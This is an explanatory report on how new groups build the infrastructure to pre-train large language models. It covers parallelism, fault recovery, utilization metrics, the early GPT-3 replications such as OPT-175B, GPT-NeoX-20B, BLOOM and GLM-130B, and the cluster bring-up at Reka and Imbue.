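# How quickly a new group can build the infrastructure to train large AI models, and whether frontier training can be replicated

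## What a new group has to build, and how to tell whether it works

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. Pre-training, the first and usually longest phase of their training, takes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and more arithmetic than a single chip could finish in a century. Developers therefore join thousands of AI chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), into a cluster, a set of servers on a fast network that can train one model together. The training stack consists of the cluster, the software that runs training on it, the data pipeline, evaluation and monitoring.

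A group that wants to train its own model has to build, rent or borrow each of these parts. How long that takes affects who can compete in AI, and it depends on the group's goal. Matching the frontier models, the most capable in existence at the time, is harder than reproducing a capability that others already have, because the frontier advances while the group builds.

Two companies have described their recent training stacks in unusual detail. *MAI-Thinking-1* covers Microsoft AI's first in-house reasoning model, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the first open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from Reflection AI, a new entrant.

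### The layers of a training stack

The bottom layer consists of the chips, the buildings that power and cool them, the network and the storage. Meta, which trained its Llama 3 models on two clusters of about 24,000 GPUs each, found that it could not change power and cooling quickly. Its schedule left no time to replace its existing air cooling, so it used that to cool hotter chips.

A new group also has to turn delivered chips into a working cluster. Reflection AI runs a 2 to 2.5 hour acceptance test on every new or repaired machine, and Microsoft AI kept several racks out of its large runs because too few of their machines were healthy. Storage can reduce performance even in a small cluster. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of a 504-GPU cluster, describes sudden performance losses where GPU capacity outgrew the storage paths. These losses appeared only at operational scale.

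The training framework runs on this hardware. It is the software that splits a model and its data across many chips and repeats the training loop. In each step, the chips read a batch of text, measure the error of the model's predictions, compute how each parameter should change to reduce that error (the gradient), and apply the change. Every so often, the framework saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which the run can restart.

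The data pipeline prepares data for the training loop. To prepare Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens, Reflection AI gathered web pages, code and scientific documents, turned scanned pages into text, removed duplicates and stored the result as ready-made sequences. During the run, a loader fetches the next batches while the chips process the current one. It also records its position in the data so that a restarted run can resume from there.

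Evaluation starts long before a model is finished. Microsoft AI and Reflection AI both train a "ladder" of models of increasing size, with the same number of tokens per parameter at each size, and judge a change to the design or data by its effect across the whole ladder. According to Microsoft AI, this is necessary because gains in small models often shrink as the computing budget grows. Both companies build mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters, the active ones, for each token. Reflection AI learned little from models with fewer than half a billion active parameters. It also reran the ladder whenever it moved to new chips or changed low-level code, to check that the prediction error stayed the same.

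A group with a good pre-training stack still lacks much of what a current model requires, because reinforcement learning needs its own set of systems. In this later phase, the model attempts tasks and learns from graded results. Inference servers run the current model to generate attempts, and sandboxes, which are isolated environments, let it run code and use tools. Graders score the results, and the trainer sends updated parameters back to the servers before their copies become too outdated. Reflection AI used about 10,500 GPUs for reinforcement learning, compared with 6,144 for pre-training. Roughly four to five GPUs generated attempts for each one that trained the model, and the sandboxes ran on more than 20 separate clusters. Small numerical differences between the inference and training software can also add up until a run collapses, which happened to Microsoft AI early on.

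### Splitting the work, and why one failure stops it

A full checkpoint of Beam took up 7.7 terabytes, and one chip holds a few hundred gigabytes at most, so the framework has to split the model as well as the data across chips. Large runs combine several ways of doing this.

Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different share of the batch. At the end of each step, the groups combine their gradients so that every copy gets the same update. Refinements split the stored parameters and optimizer state across the chips instead of keeping a full copy in every group.

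Tensor parallelism splits the individual matrices inside a layer across chips. Each chip multiplies its own piece, and the chips then merge the results. They have to communicate within every layer, many times per step, so this works well only over the fastest links.

In pipeline parallelism, successive blocks of layers sit on different chips, and each block passes its output to the next. The chips exchange little data, but the later ones sit idle until the first outputs reach them. Developers split the batch into small portions to shorten the wait.

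A mixture-of-experts model routes each token to some of its sub-networks, called experts. Expert parallelism places these experts on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold its experts. If too many tokens go to the same expert, one chip has too much to do and the others have to wait for it.

The choice among these depends on the wiring. In Reflection AI's cluster, each GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with others in its rack, but only 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) per second with GPUs in other racks. The company therefore split layers and experts only across GPUs in the same rack. A new group that copies a configuration from a cluster with different wiring may get a run that works but is very slow.

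All these methods require every participant to take part in exchanges of data. If one machine fails, the chips waiting for its data stall, as do the chips that depend on them, and the whole job stops within moments. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, in which all participants go back to the last checkpoint and rebuild their network connections. *Mycroft* (2025) cites a count of 419 interruptions in 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 pre-training, or about one every three hours. Beam's run had 103 recoveries in 21.9 days. The median recovery took under ten minutes to reach the first new step, but the cluster then needed most of an hour to regain full speed, and 19 times it crashed again before it did.

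Larger clusters fail more often and restart more slowly. At about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues still had 95% to 97% effective training time. At 100,000 GPUs, they expected a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute recovery, which leaves 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%. Their solution lets the healthy replicas keep training while the broken one restarts, which raises effective training time to 80%. They tested its effect on model quality with only 256 GPUs, so the conclusion that it does no harm at full scale is an extrapolation.

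Numerical faults can be harder to notice than crashes. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) warns that a single corrupted gradient from one machine can spread to every other machine through the shared update. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical faults to seven servers, and some investigations took days.

### What open software supplies

A new group can use existing software for parallelism. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM supplies tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, and its newer core library also handles mixture-of-experts models. Microsoft's DeepSpeed is best known for ZeRO, which spreads parameters, gradients and optimizer state over data-parallel chips. *TorchTitan* (2024) describes a PyTorch framework that combines four kinds of parallelism with checkpointing, logging, debugging tools and tested recipes for Llama 3.1.

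Reflection AI based its framework, Unicron, on Megatron-LM and used open code for attention, communication between experts, and inference. It still wrote its own job scheduler, a service that detects and retests faulty machines, a checkpointing service, and a system for collecting metrics. On about 6,000 GPUs, the conventional method of collecting metrics took about 15 seconds for each step it measured, and Reflection AI's system took about one. Microsoft AI wrote a reinforcement learning framework called Rocket because it found no open one that could run asynchronously across several thousand GPUs.

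So the free software covers the middle of the stack well but covers the edges, where it meets a particular cluster, rather badly. It also leaves out tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain from practice that papers and code do not convey. Two people were always on call during Beam's run, and they kept a logbook of every failure so that the next shift could look up the fix. Another company can keep its own logbook, but the entries in Beam's describe the machines used in that run.

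Because of this kind of borrowing, "from scratch" can be ambiguous. A model trained from scratch starts from random weights rather than from a model someone else has already trained, while software written from scratch is newly written code. Beam is a from-scratch model, but the framework it uses is not from scratch. Microsoft AI says that both its model and its framework, YOLO, are from scratch, though YOLO runs on PyTorch and draws on lessons from all three open frameworks. A model that starts from random weights can still be distilled, which means it is trained on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Microsoft AI says that it did not distill from any third-party model.

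### Measuring a stack

Two ratios describe how well a stack turns chips into training. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of the chips' theoretical peak arithmetic that goes into the model's own computation. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and calculations that the software repeats to save memory do not count. Goodput, in Microsoft AI's definition, is the ideal duration of a run divided by its actual duration, so that failures and slowdowns lower it. Together they give the length of a run:

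run time = training FLOP / (chips × peak FLOP per second × MFU × goodput)

A common estimate for the numerator is six operations per active parameter per token. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) adds a term for attention that grows with the length of the text, following the calculation in Google's 2022 PaLM paper.

At 90% goodput and 40% MFU, a cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, does 3.6×10^18 useful operations per second and finishes a run of 5×10^24 FLOP in about 16 days. At 11% MFU, the utilization reported for Elon Musk's company xAI, the same run takes about 58 days. Finishing in 16 days at that utilization would require about 36,000 chips.

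A poor stack thus wastes time or chips well before it makes training impossible, and a rich newcomer can compensate for weak engineering by buying more chips, up to a point. The extra chips bring extra failures, so goodput falls just as the group relies on size to make up for low MFU. If failures come faster than the cluster can restart and reach its next checkpoint, the run makes no progress. The formula also doesn't measure the quality of the finished model, and a fast run on corrupted gradients or bad data wastes the whole cluster.

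Beam's training run provides a check on the formula. Training 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. With Reflection AI's own figures for peak speed (2.25×10^15 FLOP per second), average MFU (18%) and goodput (77.0%), the formula gives about 20 days on 6,144 chips, compared with the 21.9 days the run actually took.

The two companies define goodput differently, however. Reflection AI counts the share of time spent on steps that survive into the final model. It counts the slow hour after a restart against MFU instead, which is why its MFU averaged 18% although its steady rate was 21%. Microsoft AI counts such slowdowns against goodput. On Microsoft's definition Beam's 77% would be nearer 66%, so comparing the 77% directly with Microsoft's 90% understates the gap. A low MFU can be a sign of inexperience, but it can also result from a deliberate trade-off.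 Microsoft AI, for example, gave up some speed so that two identical runs produce identical models, which makes faults easier to find.

### Three clocks and several starting dates

Public claims about how fast a group built its stack tend to mix three durations. Time to first model runs from the group's start to its first released model trained from scratch. Time to the frontier runs from the same start to a model that matches the best of its day, which many groups never produce. The third is the time until the stack runs efficiently. A group can release a model long before that point, as the example at 11% implies, and work on efficiency continues after the release. Reflection AI raised goodput from 73.2% to 92.3% within a single run by changing settings such as alert thresholds and checkpoint frequency. A new model design can undo part of the gain in MFU and require the group to tune the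 stack again.

People often quote the length of the training run instead of any of these. Beam's pre-training lasted about three weeks, but before it Reflection AI had brought several clusters of different hardware generations into service, trained its ladder and tried earlier versions of the model.

The time a group takes to produce its first model depends on the starting date chosen as well as the end date. Suppose a company incorporates in January, announces itself in July, receives its chips in November and releases a model the following March. Its time to first model is fourteen, eight or four months, depending on which event is the start, and a company that wants to look fast will choose the latest one it can. Counting from incorporation includes the months of raising money and hiring, which a newcomer cannot skip. Counting from the delivery of chips isolates the engineering on the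 final cluster but leaves out whatever the team wrote and tested on rented machines beforehand. For a new team inside a large, old company, the date of incorporation is irrelevant, and the nearest equivalent is the date the team formed. A comparison between two groups is fair only if both are measured from the same kind of event.

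## The first attempts to replicate GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. It sold access to the model but did not release the parameters or training software, so anyone who wanted a similar model had to build a training stack and run it. In 2022 Ben Cottier, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, studied who had done this and what it took. He found 13 "GPT-3-like" models up to September 2022. These were dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, trained with at least 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3 took about 3.1×10^23). Most of his figures are estimates from papers, author lists and conversations with the people who built the models. The ranges given with them below are his 90% confidence intervals.

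### Seven months or twenty-three

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, caught up first. Its model Gopher finished training in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3 came out, and Cottier is 90% confident that no other model beat GPT-3 sooner. But DeepMind had a head start. Geoffrey Irving, who joined from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that work on larger language models began soon after he arrived and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier considers DeepMind's catch-up unusually fast and doubts that it generalises.

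In Cottier's judgement, Meta was the first group to set out to copy GPT-3 and succeed. It published OPT-175B in May 2022, about 23 months after GPT-3, but it was not working on the project for most of that time. Cottier estimates that the project took 78 days from its start to the trained model, which Meta published four months later. The training run ended on 6 January 2022, so the project started around 20 October 2021, some 17 months after GPT-3 appeared.

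The 78 days also don't show how long a newcomer would need, because Meta had already released dense models of up to 13 billion parameters and sparse ones of up to 1.1 trillion (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*). For OPT-175B, the team combined Meta's own software for splitting a model across chips with NVIDIA's open Megatron-LM.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up that had reportedly raised $34.5 million, trained the 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1-Jumbo by about June 2021 (between April and August), roughly a year after GPT-3. Cottier rates it as similar to GPT-3. Google had far more money and chips but took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM. Cottier attributes the delay to a lack of interest in scaling language models rather than a lack of ability. The lag behind GPT-3 therefore depends a good deal on when each group decided to try, which makes it a poor measure of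 how long the engineering takes.

### What went wrong in the OPT-175B run

Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 A100 GPUs, and its engineers kept a logbook of the run. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) announced the release of the logbook and the code, partly to show how much human work an unstable run takes. In *OPT-175B*, Lockwood says the logbook was 114 pages long and infers from its vocabulary that the machines were in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

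Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts over two months. Each time, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the suspect ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 servers. Zhang and colleagues estimate from the difference between the two counts that the software also restarted the run automatically at least 70 times. Manual and automatic restarts together averaged about one every 14 hours. The rate per GPU was more than twice that of Reflection AI's Beam run.

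The run also became numerically unstable. The loss, which measures the model's prediction error, should fall during training, but OPT's repeatedly shot up. The engineers restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate (which sets the size of each parameter update). OPT stored its weights as 16-bit numbers, a format that rounds very small gradients to zero, so the software multiplied the loss by a scaling factor and adjusted it during the run. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the loss tended to diverge when this factor crashed towards zero and the outputs of the model's last layer spiked. They therefore chose checkpoints where the factor was still at least 1 and after which those outputs shrank.

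Their other attempts had mixed results. Capping the size of gradients more tightly helped early in the run. They also tried a simpler optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates), but it soon stopped making progress and they switched back. Moving to a newer version of Megatron-LM mid-run reduced the pressure on the last layer's outputs and made training faster.

The team had copied most of GPT-3's published settings to lower the risk of instability, but still had to find these fixes by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier publications generally omit such details. They also admit they could not test the mid-run changes one by one without far more compute. A new group can therefore learn from the logbook what the engineers did and in what order, but not always which changes helped.

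Lockwood uses the total computation in OPT's training run to estimate how much time the run lost. At the reported speed of 147 trillion operations per second on each GPU, 4.3×10^23 FLOP should take about 33 or 34 days. The run lasted 63 days, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, although Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, gives 56. He puts uptime at between 51.7% and 58.9%. This measure is close to goodput as Microsoft AI defines it, and OPT's figure is well below the 90% of Microsoft's own run.

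OPT's training speed looks good, at 47% of the chip's peak, but its MFU was probably lower. The training schedule covered 300 billion tokens, which at six operations per parameter per token comes to 3.15×10^23 FLOP. The reported total is more than a third higher, probably because it includes repeated calculations, which MFU excludes. Without them, utilization would be about 35%.

Zhang and colleagues found that when the prompt contained no worked examples, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 tasks and did worse on 3, with erratic results on a few others. With one or several examples, its average score was lower than GPT-3's. Differences in testing may explain part of the gap, since the team could not reproduce GPT-3's published score on one task even with OpenAI's own model. OPT-175B also tended to repeat itself and produced toxic text more often than the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold.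 Cottier judged the replication successful, which is fair for a project that aimed to match GPT-3 roughly, but OPT-175B came two years after GPT-3 and was no better. By then DeepMind and Google both had stronger models.

### Groups that trained on other people's chips

EleutherAI was a volunteer collective that formed in July 2020 to make a public replication of GPT-3. According to its own history, *EleutherAI* (2022), the early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They began on chips that Google lent to researchers for free. VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3* reports that they concluded a GPT-3-like model would take more than two years to train on those chips. Then CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computing power, offered its hardware in exchange for an open model that its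 customers could use. EleutherAI spent none of its own money on chips for the project, and CoreWeave got to test its new equipment on a demanding job.

The collective first trained models of 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters. Its largest, GPT-NeoX-20B, finished training on 25 January 2022, 18 months after the group began. As far as Black, Biderman and colleagues knew, it was the largest dense language model with public weights at the time (*GPT-NeoX-20B*, 2022). InfoQ reported that the model's accuracy on common benchmarks fell between that of Curie and DaVinci, two GPT-3 models of different sizes (*EleutherAI Open-Sources 20 Billion Parameter AI Language Model GPT-NeoX-20B*, 2022).

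Cottier counts GPT-NeoX-20B as a failed replication of GPT-3 because it is much smaller and clearly weaker. A reply to his study objects that EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters partly by choice. Sid Black, the model's main contributor, told Cottier that the team lacked compute more than talent, and Cottier is 65% confident that with enough chips the team could have replicated GPT-3 by February 2022. Both explanations can be true, since a group using donated hardware chooses its model's size within the limits of what the donor supplies. Either way, GPT-NeoX-20B is only weak evidence that inexperience kept the volunteers from training a larger model.

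BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, followed in July 2022. It came from BigScience, an open collaboration that the AI company Hugging Face started with French public research bodies. The French state paid for about €3 million of computing time on a public supercomputer. Stas Bekman of Hugging Face told Cottier that a few dozen people worked on the modelling, but that only "probably three" were in the engineering group. Cottier rates BLOOM, too, as similar to GPT-3.

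Tsinghua University's GLM-130B shows how quickly a prepared team can use chips once it has them. Zhipu AI, a Chinese start-up, agreed on 26 April 2022 to sponsor the computing. The team tested for another week and started training on 6 May, using 96 servers with eight A100s each. It announced the model on 4 August, little more than three months after Zhipu's offer. Cottier thinks GLM-130B was probably better than GPT-3.

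The sponsored groups still had close ties to industry. Cottier is 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a well-funded company doing machine learning research or from a collaboration with one.

### Why the second GPT-3 cost less

Cottier estimates that the final training run of GPT-3 cost about $12 million ($5 million to $33 million) and that of OPT-175B about $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million), roughly a seventh as much. He attributes most of the fall to better chips. OpenAI used NVIDIA's V100, whereas Meta used the A100, which rented for a similar price but had 2.5 times the peak speed and memory. He concludes that the A100 could be up to six times more efficient. That seems high, because the extra V100s needed to hold the model would also add computing power. The A100's speed explains a factor of 2.5, but the rest of the sevenfold drop is harder to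 explain, especially because the estimate of GPT-3's cost is so uncertain.

The cost of the final run also excludes experiments, smaller models and downtime, which Zhang and colleagues estimate roughly doubled the carbon emissions of OPT-175B. If spending rose in proportion to emissions, the project's computing cost was closer to $3.4 million.

By the time Meta published OPT-175B, a cheaper recipe existed. In March 2022 DeepMind published the scaling law behind its model Chinchilla, which predicts the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

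L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 2.0025. Cottier then looked for the least compute that would reach the same loss. He found that a model of about 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens would do it with 1.05×10^23 FLOP, a third of GPT-3's compute. A model of this size is also much easier to split across chips, though Cottier notes that equal loss does not guarantee equal results on particular tasks.

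EleutherAI came close to having enough compute for DeepMind's new recipe. Cottier estimates that GPT-NeoX-20B took 9.3×10^22 FLOP, which is almost 90% of what the recipe required and about 0.3 times GPT-3's compute (he mistakenly writes roughly three times). But DeepMind published the recipe about two months after EleutherAI's run had ended, and following it would have taken a dataset of more than a trillion tokens.

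### How much experience is worth in chips

An experienced team wastes less compute, so it can replicate a model on a smaller budget. Cottier put this into a simple formula, which one can write as:

compute budget = ideal cost × K × D / U

The ideal cost, about $0.82 million, is the price of running GPT-3's 3.14×10^23 FLOP on A100s that always run at peak speed, rented at Google Cloud's list price. K is the project's total compute divided by the final run's compute, so failed attempts and experiments raise it. D is the price the team pays as a share of the list price, and U is the team's utilization of the chips. Cottier worked through three cases.

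| Team | K | D | U | Budget from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory with its own cluster | 2 | 0.30 | 0.5 | $1.0 million |
| Start-up with four engineers, each with at least a year's experience | 4 | 0.35 | 0.4 | $2.9 million |
| Four people with two years' experience between them, on rented chips | 5 | 0.63 | 0.3 | $8.6 million |

His published conclusions use rounder figures and are a little more cautious. A leading laboratory could have produced a GPT-3 equivalent by May 2022 for about $2 million of compute ($0.5 million to $5 million). A team of four with a combined two years of full-time experience with billion-parameter models would have needed about $10 million ($3 million to $30 million). The two ranges overlap between $3 million and $5 million.

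In the table, the least experienced team pays almost nine times as much as the laboratory. Extra experiments and failed runs account for a factor of 2.5, lower utilization for 1.7, and renting hardware instead of owning it for 2.1. Renting has more to do with capital than with skill, but Cottier includes it because talented teams tend to work at companies that own their hardware. On his assumptions, an inexperienced team rich enough to buy its own cluster would pay closer to four times as much as the laboratory.

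GPT-NeoX-20B does not fit the table well. The volunteers reached a utilization of about 0.38, higher than in the table's bottom row. They spent only a third of their compute on preliminary work, which makes K about 1.5, lower than Cottier assumed even for a leading laboratory. Stella Biderman, another main contributor, told him that this was exceptional. The team had already trained several smaller models, and she said it "probably got a bit lucky" with so little testing. By contrast, Meta AI warns that the experiments before a final run can sometimes use ten times the resources of the run itself.

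Cottier is 70% confident in the broad implications of his model, provided the required budget and talent can be off by a factor of two in either direction. He admits that the model is crude and that utilization does not rise in proportion to a team's experience. The model estimates how many dollars inexperience adds to the cost, but not how much time it adds. Cottier expects the four people to need many more hours of work than a top team, but he does not estimate how many.

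Much of this experience is in infrastructure. From the contributions listed in the papers, Cottier found that about 40% of the people on these teams (15% to 60%) had worked on training infrastructure, model parallelism, scaling or training efficiency. OPT-175B had a core team of 11, so 40% would be four or five people.

He also asked how much sooner the replications would have arrived if someone had published the code for training GPT-3 beforehand. He guesses two months (one to six) for EleutherAI and two weeks for Meta. The difference between these guesses is plausible because Meta already had people who could write most of that code.

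Recovery from failures has become more routine since then. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a course for supercomputer users who may never have trained a large language model, covers checkpointing and automatic restarts. According to Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, checkpoints kept in GPU memory would let training continue even on clusters of millions of GPUs.

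## Reka and Imbue: two start-ups on new clusters

EleutherAI and BigScience trained on machines that a sponsor or a public computing centre ran for them. Reka AI and Imbue, two start-ups that trained large models in 2023 and 2024, used clusters so new that much of the hardware failed at first. Both published unusually detailed accounts of how they got their clusters working.

### Reka's first year

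Reka began with people who had trained large models before. JawaPos' *Bukan Sekadar Pengguna AI, Founder Asal Indonesia Bangun Teknologi yang Dilirik Global* dates the company to 2022 and reports that its chief executive, Dani Yogatama, had spent six years at Google DeepMind. Yi Tay, the last co-founder to join, left Google around the start of April 2023. He had helped lead the work on Google's PaLM 2 language model and trained a 20-billion-parameter model, UL2, as a personal project. Some of the others were former colleagues, and some had just finished their doctorates. Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*, an interview with Tay, puts the company at 20 employees, with no more than five on pre-training.

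In *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness*, Tay claims that Reka matched Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 in less than a year while building everything from scratch. His post is undated, but the blogger Simon Willison (2024) linked to it on 7 March 2024. The claim therefore almost certainly refers to Reka Flash, a 21-billion-parameter model released on 12 February 2024, according to Reka's list of announcements. That was ten months after Tay left Google but more than a year after Reka was founded. Reka trained the model from scratch, but its software relied on PyTorch and other free components.

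Reka had committed to an order of H100s, NVIDIA's newest chip at the time, but the delivery date slipped. For much of 2023 it had about 500 of the older A100s. *Reka Core, Flash, and Edge* (Ormazabal, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 90% of the company's computing power came online in mid-December. At its peak, Reka had about 2,500 H100s and 2,500 A100s, spread over as many as six clusters.

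Reka Flash appeared about eight weeks after the December delivery, and training it took several weeks on several hundred H100s. Reka was extremely fast if measured from the delivery, but its engineers had already spent months setting up their software and training models on the A100s.

### Differences between rented clusters

Tay had expected to calculate from the number of chips how much computation Reka could do, and therefore what model it could train, but the hardware was so unreliable that these calculations were useless. Some clusters needed only minor fixes, while others failed every few hours because of bad cabling or faulty GPUs. Even clusters from the same provider differed widely. On some, the machines were stable but the file system was so slow that saving a checkpoint timed out. On others, MFU fell sharply whenever a colleague copied a large dataset. Tay also complains that some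 providers accidentally deleted checkpoints.

Ormazabal and colleagues give the average number of machine failures per week at four unnamed providers. The last column converts these into a rate per 100 machines, assuming eight chips in each. "Early" means the first weeks after the provider handed over the cluster.

| Provider and phase | Chips in use | Failures per week | Failures per 100 machines per week |
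|---|---|---|---|
| A, early | 2,000 | more than 20 | more than 8 |
| A, later | 2,000 | 3 | 1.2 |
| B, early and later | 300 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C, early | 100 | more than 30 | more than 240 |
| C, later | 100 | 3 | 24 |
| C, later | 300 | 3 | 8 |
| D | 300 | 2 | 5 |

Even after the early phase, the highest failure rate is about 45 times the lowest. In its first weeks, provider C's cluster of about a dozen machines had more than four failures a day. Later it had three a week, whether Reka used 100 chips or 300. This could be because the same few machines kept failing, but the numbers are too small and rough to be sure.

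Ormazabal and colleagues think a key factor is whether earlier customers had already used the cluster for distributed training. If they are right, some of the trouble a new group has in its first months comes from being the first to use the machines this way, and a more experienced team would have it too.

The early instability could also return when the provider added machines. Tay describes a typical order for 1,000 H100s, in which the provider delivers 500 on the agreed date and then adds a few machines every few weeks. Each addition may include a bad machine that stops the whole job, and the instability can last for days or weeks.

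Refunds covered little of the loss. If one machine out of 60 fails and the job stops for four hours, the provider counts four lost machine-hours, but the customer has lost 240. Tay told Latent Space that he would have valued a provider willing to share the larger loss. As far as he knew, none of the big cloud companies did.

### Why Google's code stayed behind

Tay never had to do this kind of work at Google, where he could reach his data and jobs from anywhere and a dedicated team looked after the hardware. He once accidentally left the UL2 training job running for a month, and it never failed. He is not sure how much of this reliability came from Google's own chips, called TPUs, and suspects the hardware team's competence mattered more.

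The training frameworks he knew best were Google's T5X and Mesh TensorFlow, but they had little support outside Google, were more or less obsolete and would have been hard to use for colleagues who had never worked there. Reka chose PyTorch because most of the team could use it. It also stayed with GPUs because by the time it might have considered TPUs, it was already training models and switching would have taken too much work.

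Tay, one of the most experienced people in the company, spent his first months struggling with git, Docker and other tools that are routine elsewhere. He was also surprised that, with some outside code, he had to write a converter before he could change how a model was split across chips, because he had assumed that every framework did this automatically.

Reka wrote its own monitoring tools, a more efficient way of saving checkpoints, and workflows for moving between clusters. Nearly every cluster needed its own fixes. Reka also installed Ceph, a distributed file system, which made storage much faster but took effort to maintain. Large AI companies have software that sends each job to whichever cluster is free, but Tay considered that out of reach for a new start-up.

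The engineers decided how often to save a checkpoint based on how stable the cluster was. Tay thought saving more often was worthwhile if it slowed training by only 1% or 2%. With a slow file system, however, Tay recalled from memory that a single checkpoint of a 20-billion-parameter model could take about half an hour. The team also took turns watching the runs, because a job that failed at night would otherwise leave the chips idle until morning.

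### Fewer trial runs

Tay and his colleagues could take with them a sense of what was likely to work. Reka lacked the computing power for a ladder of test models like those of Microsoft AI and Reflection AI. It ran only a few short tests, changed many things at once and relied on instinct for the rest. Researchers call a large run with so little testing a "yolo run".

Tay needed almost no tests to choose the model's design. At Google he had helped compare many variants of the transformer, the standard design for language models, and had seen that most made no difference. Reka adopted the few changes he trusted. All of them had been published, so a newcomer could have copied them too, but would have had to work out which of the many published improvements were worth adopting.

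Tay gives prior experience as a reason for Reka's speed, which is plausible. But his story is weak evidence for it, because a team with the same background whose gamble had failed would probably not have written a blog post about it. Tay says that the yolo runs "fortunately turned out well". In the interview, he said he had not known how good the first model would be, but had been confident that the team could improve it within a few attempts.

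The results support a modest version of his claim. In a blind test of text conversations, Ormazabal and colleagues gave each model an Elo score, which is based on how often raters prefer its answers to another model's. Reka Flash scored 1020, GPT-3.5 Turbo 1012, and Gemini Pro 950. The raters came from an outside firm, but Reka chose the questions and ran the comparison.

GPT-4 was 11 months old when Flash came out. Reka aimed for GPT-4's level with a larger model, Reka Core, announced on 15 April 2024. In the same test, Core scored 1091 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1062. The newer GPT-4 Turbo scored 1227. Under the usual Elo formula, that 136-point lead over Core means raters would prefer Turbo's answers about two times in three. Core also matched the older GPT-4 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, with 38% correct, but Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached 50%.

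These are Reka's own figures, and the scores for competitors on GPQA come from other companies' reports. The public LMSYS leaderboard, which Core entered in seventh place according to Latent Space, provides some outside confirmation. A team of this size had roughly caught up with the frontier of a year earlier.

### Imbue's 4,088 GPUs

Kanjun Qiu and Josh Albrecht founded Imbue in 2021. They had run two earlier start-ups together, as Konrad and Cai reported in Forbes. Imbue later planned to pre-train models with more than 100 billion parameters, and in early 2024 it trained one with 70 billion.

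Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* describes the cluster, which had 4,088 H100s in 511 machines. Imbue set it up with Voltage Park, which also provides such clusters to other customers. Three tiers of network switches were supposed to let any GPU exchange data with any other at 400 gigabits per second. Part of the design was custom-made, because the usual H100 cluster of the time had about 1,000 GPUs and two tiers, as Albrecht explained in Latent Space's *State of the Art* (2024).

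Imbue's engineers first installed Linux remotely on one machine, then used it to install the operating system on all the others over the network. At first, the machines' clocks were so wrong that the machines rejected the security certificates of the servers that supplied their software. About 10% of the machines, or around 50, did not boot, mostly because of physical problems such as miswired cables, broken power supplies and GPUs that the machines did not detect. Imbue sent some machines back to Dell, the manufacturer, for testing and used the working ones in the meantime.

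Next, each machine had to run a real GPU workload by itself, and many could not. In around a quarter of them, the engineers had to reseat the internal cables that carry data to and from the GPUs. The cables were fragile and ran between the casing and the GPUs, so anyone who worked on a GPU was likely to knock them loose. To reseat a GPU, technicians had to slide a 200-pound server out of its rack and remove the cables in the way.

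Next, the network's management software could not detect the 320 switches, although they had power and cables. The top tier was meant to join the whole cluster, but its design turned out to create eight separate networks with no path between them. After the rewiring, almost every switch port showed a high temperature, in some cases above 70°C, before it had carried any data. Gaps between the switches were letting hot air flow back to the front of the racks.

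Many connections were also intermittent, which showed up only when they were in use. The network could route around a few bad links, but not reliably once about 10% of it had problems. During this period Imbue trained on whichever 100 to 200 machines seemed to work.

The engineers wrote a stress test to find the bad links faster. It pushed as much data as possible through every port at once. A single large training-style job would have been a weaker test, because its communication software keeps traffic inside each machine when possible. Most ports exceeded 97% of their theoretical capacity, and some switches crashed. Imbue kept the ports that were still working at the end of the day and turned off the rest for repair.

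### Health checks and restarts

A machine can pass a stress test and break the following week, so Imbue wrote health checks that returned a yes or no for each machine. Most were quick and covered problems such as GPU memory errors, full disks and old firmware. One checked every line of a machine's boot log against a list of expected lines. Slower tests measured the speed of the GPUs and loaded the network for about 15 minutes to catch links that dropped out now and then. The slowest checked for random stalls in jobs that spanned several machines. It could take 12 to 24 hours, so Imbue normally ran it only on new machines or when it suspected a problem.

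When a run crashed, a program repeated the checks on every available machine, chose the healthiest and restarted the run from the latest checkpoint. Other scripts read the network's event log, turned off failing links, requested repairs and turned the links back on afterwards. Imbue automated this because it had too few people to make constant repairs by hand.

Some failures produced no useful error message. One machine would stop responding, and all the others would wait until a ten-minute limit ran out. Imbue changed NVIDIA's communication library to log each operation, and the engineers then looked for the machine whose entries were missing.

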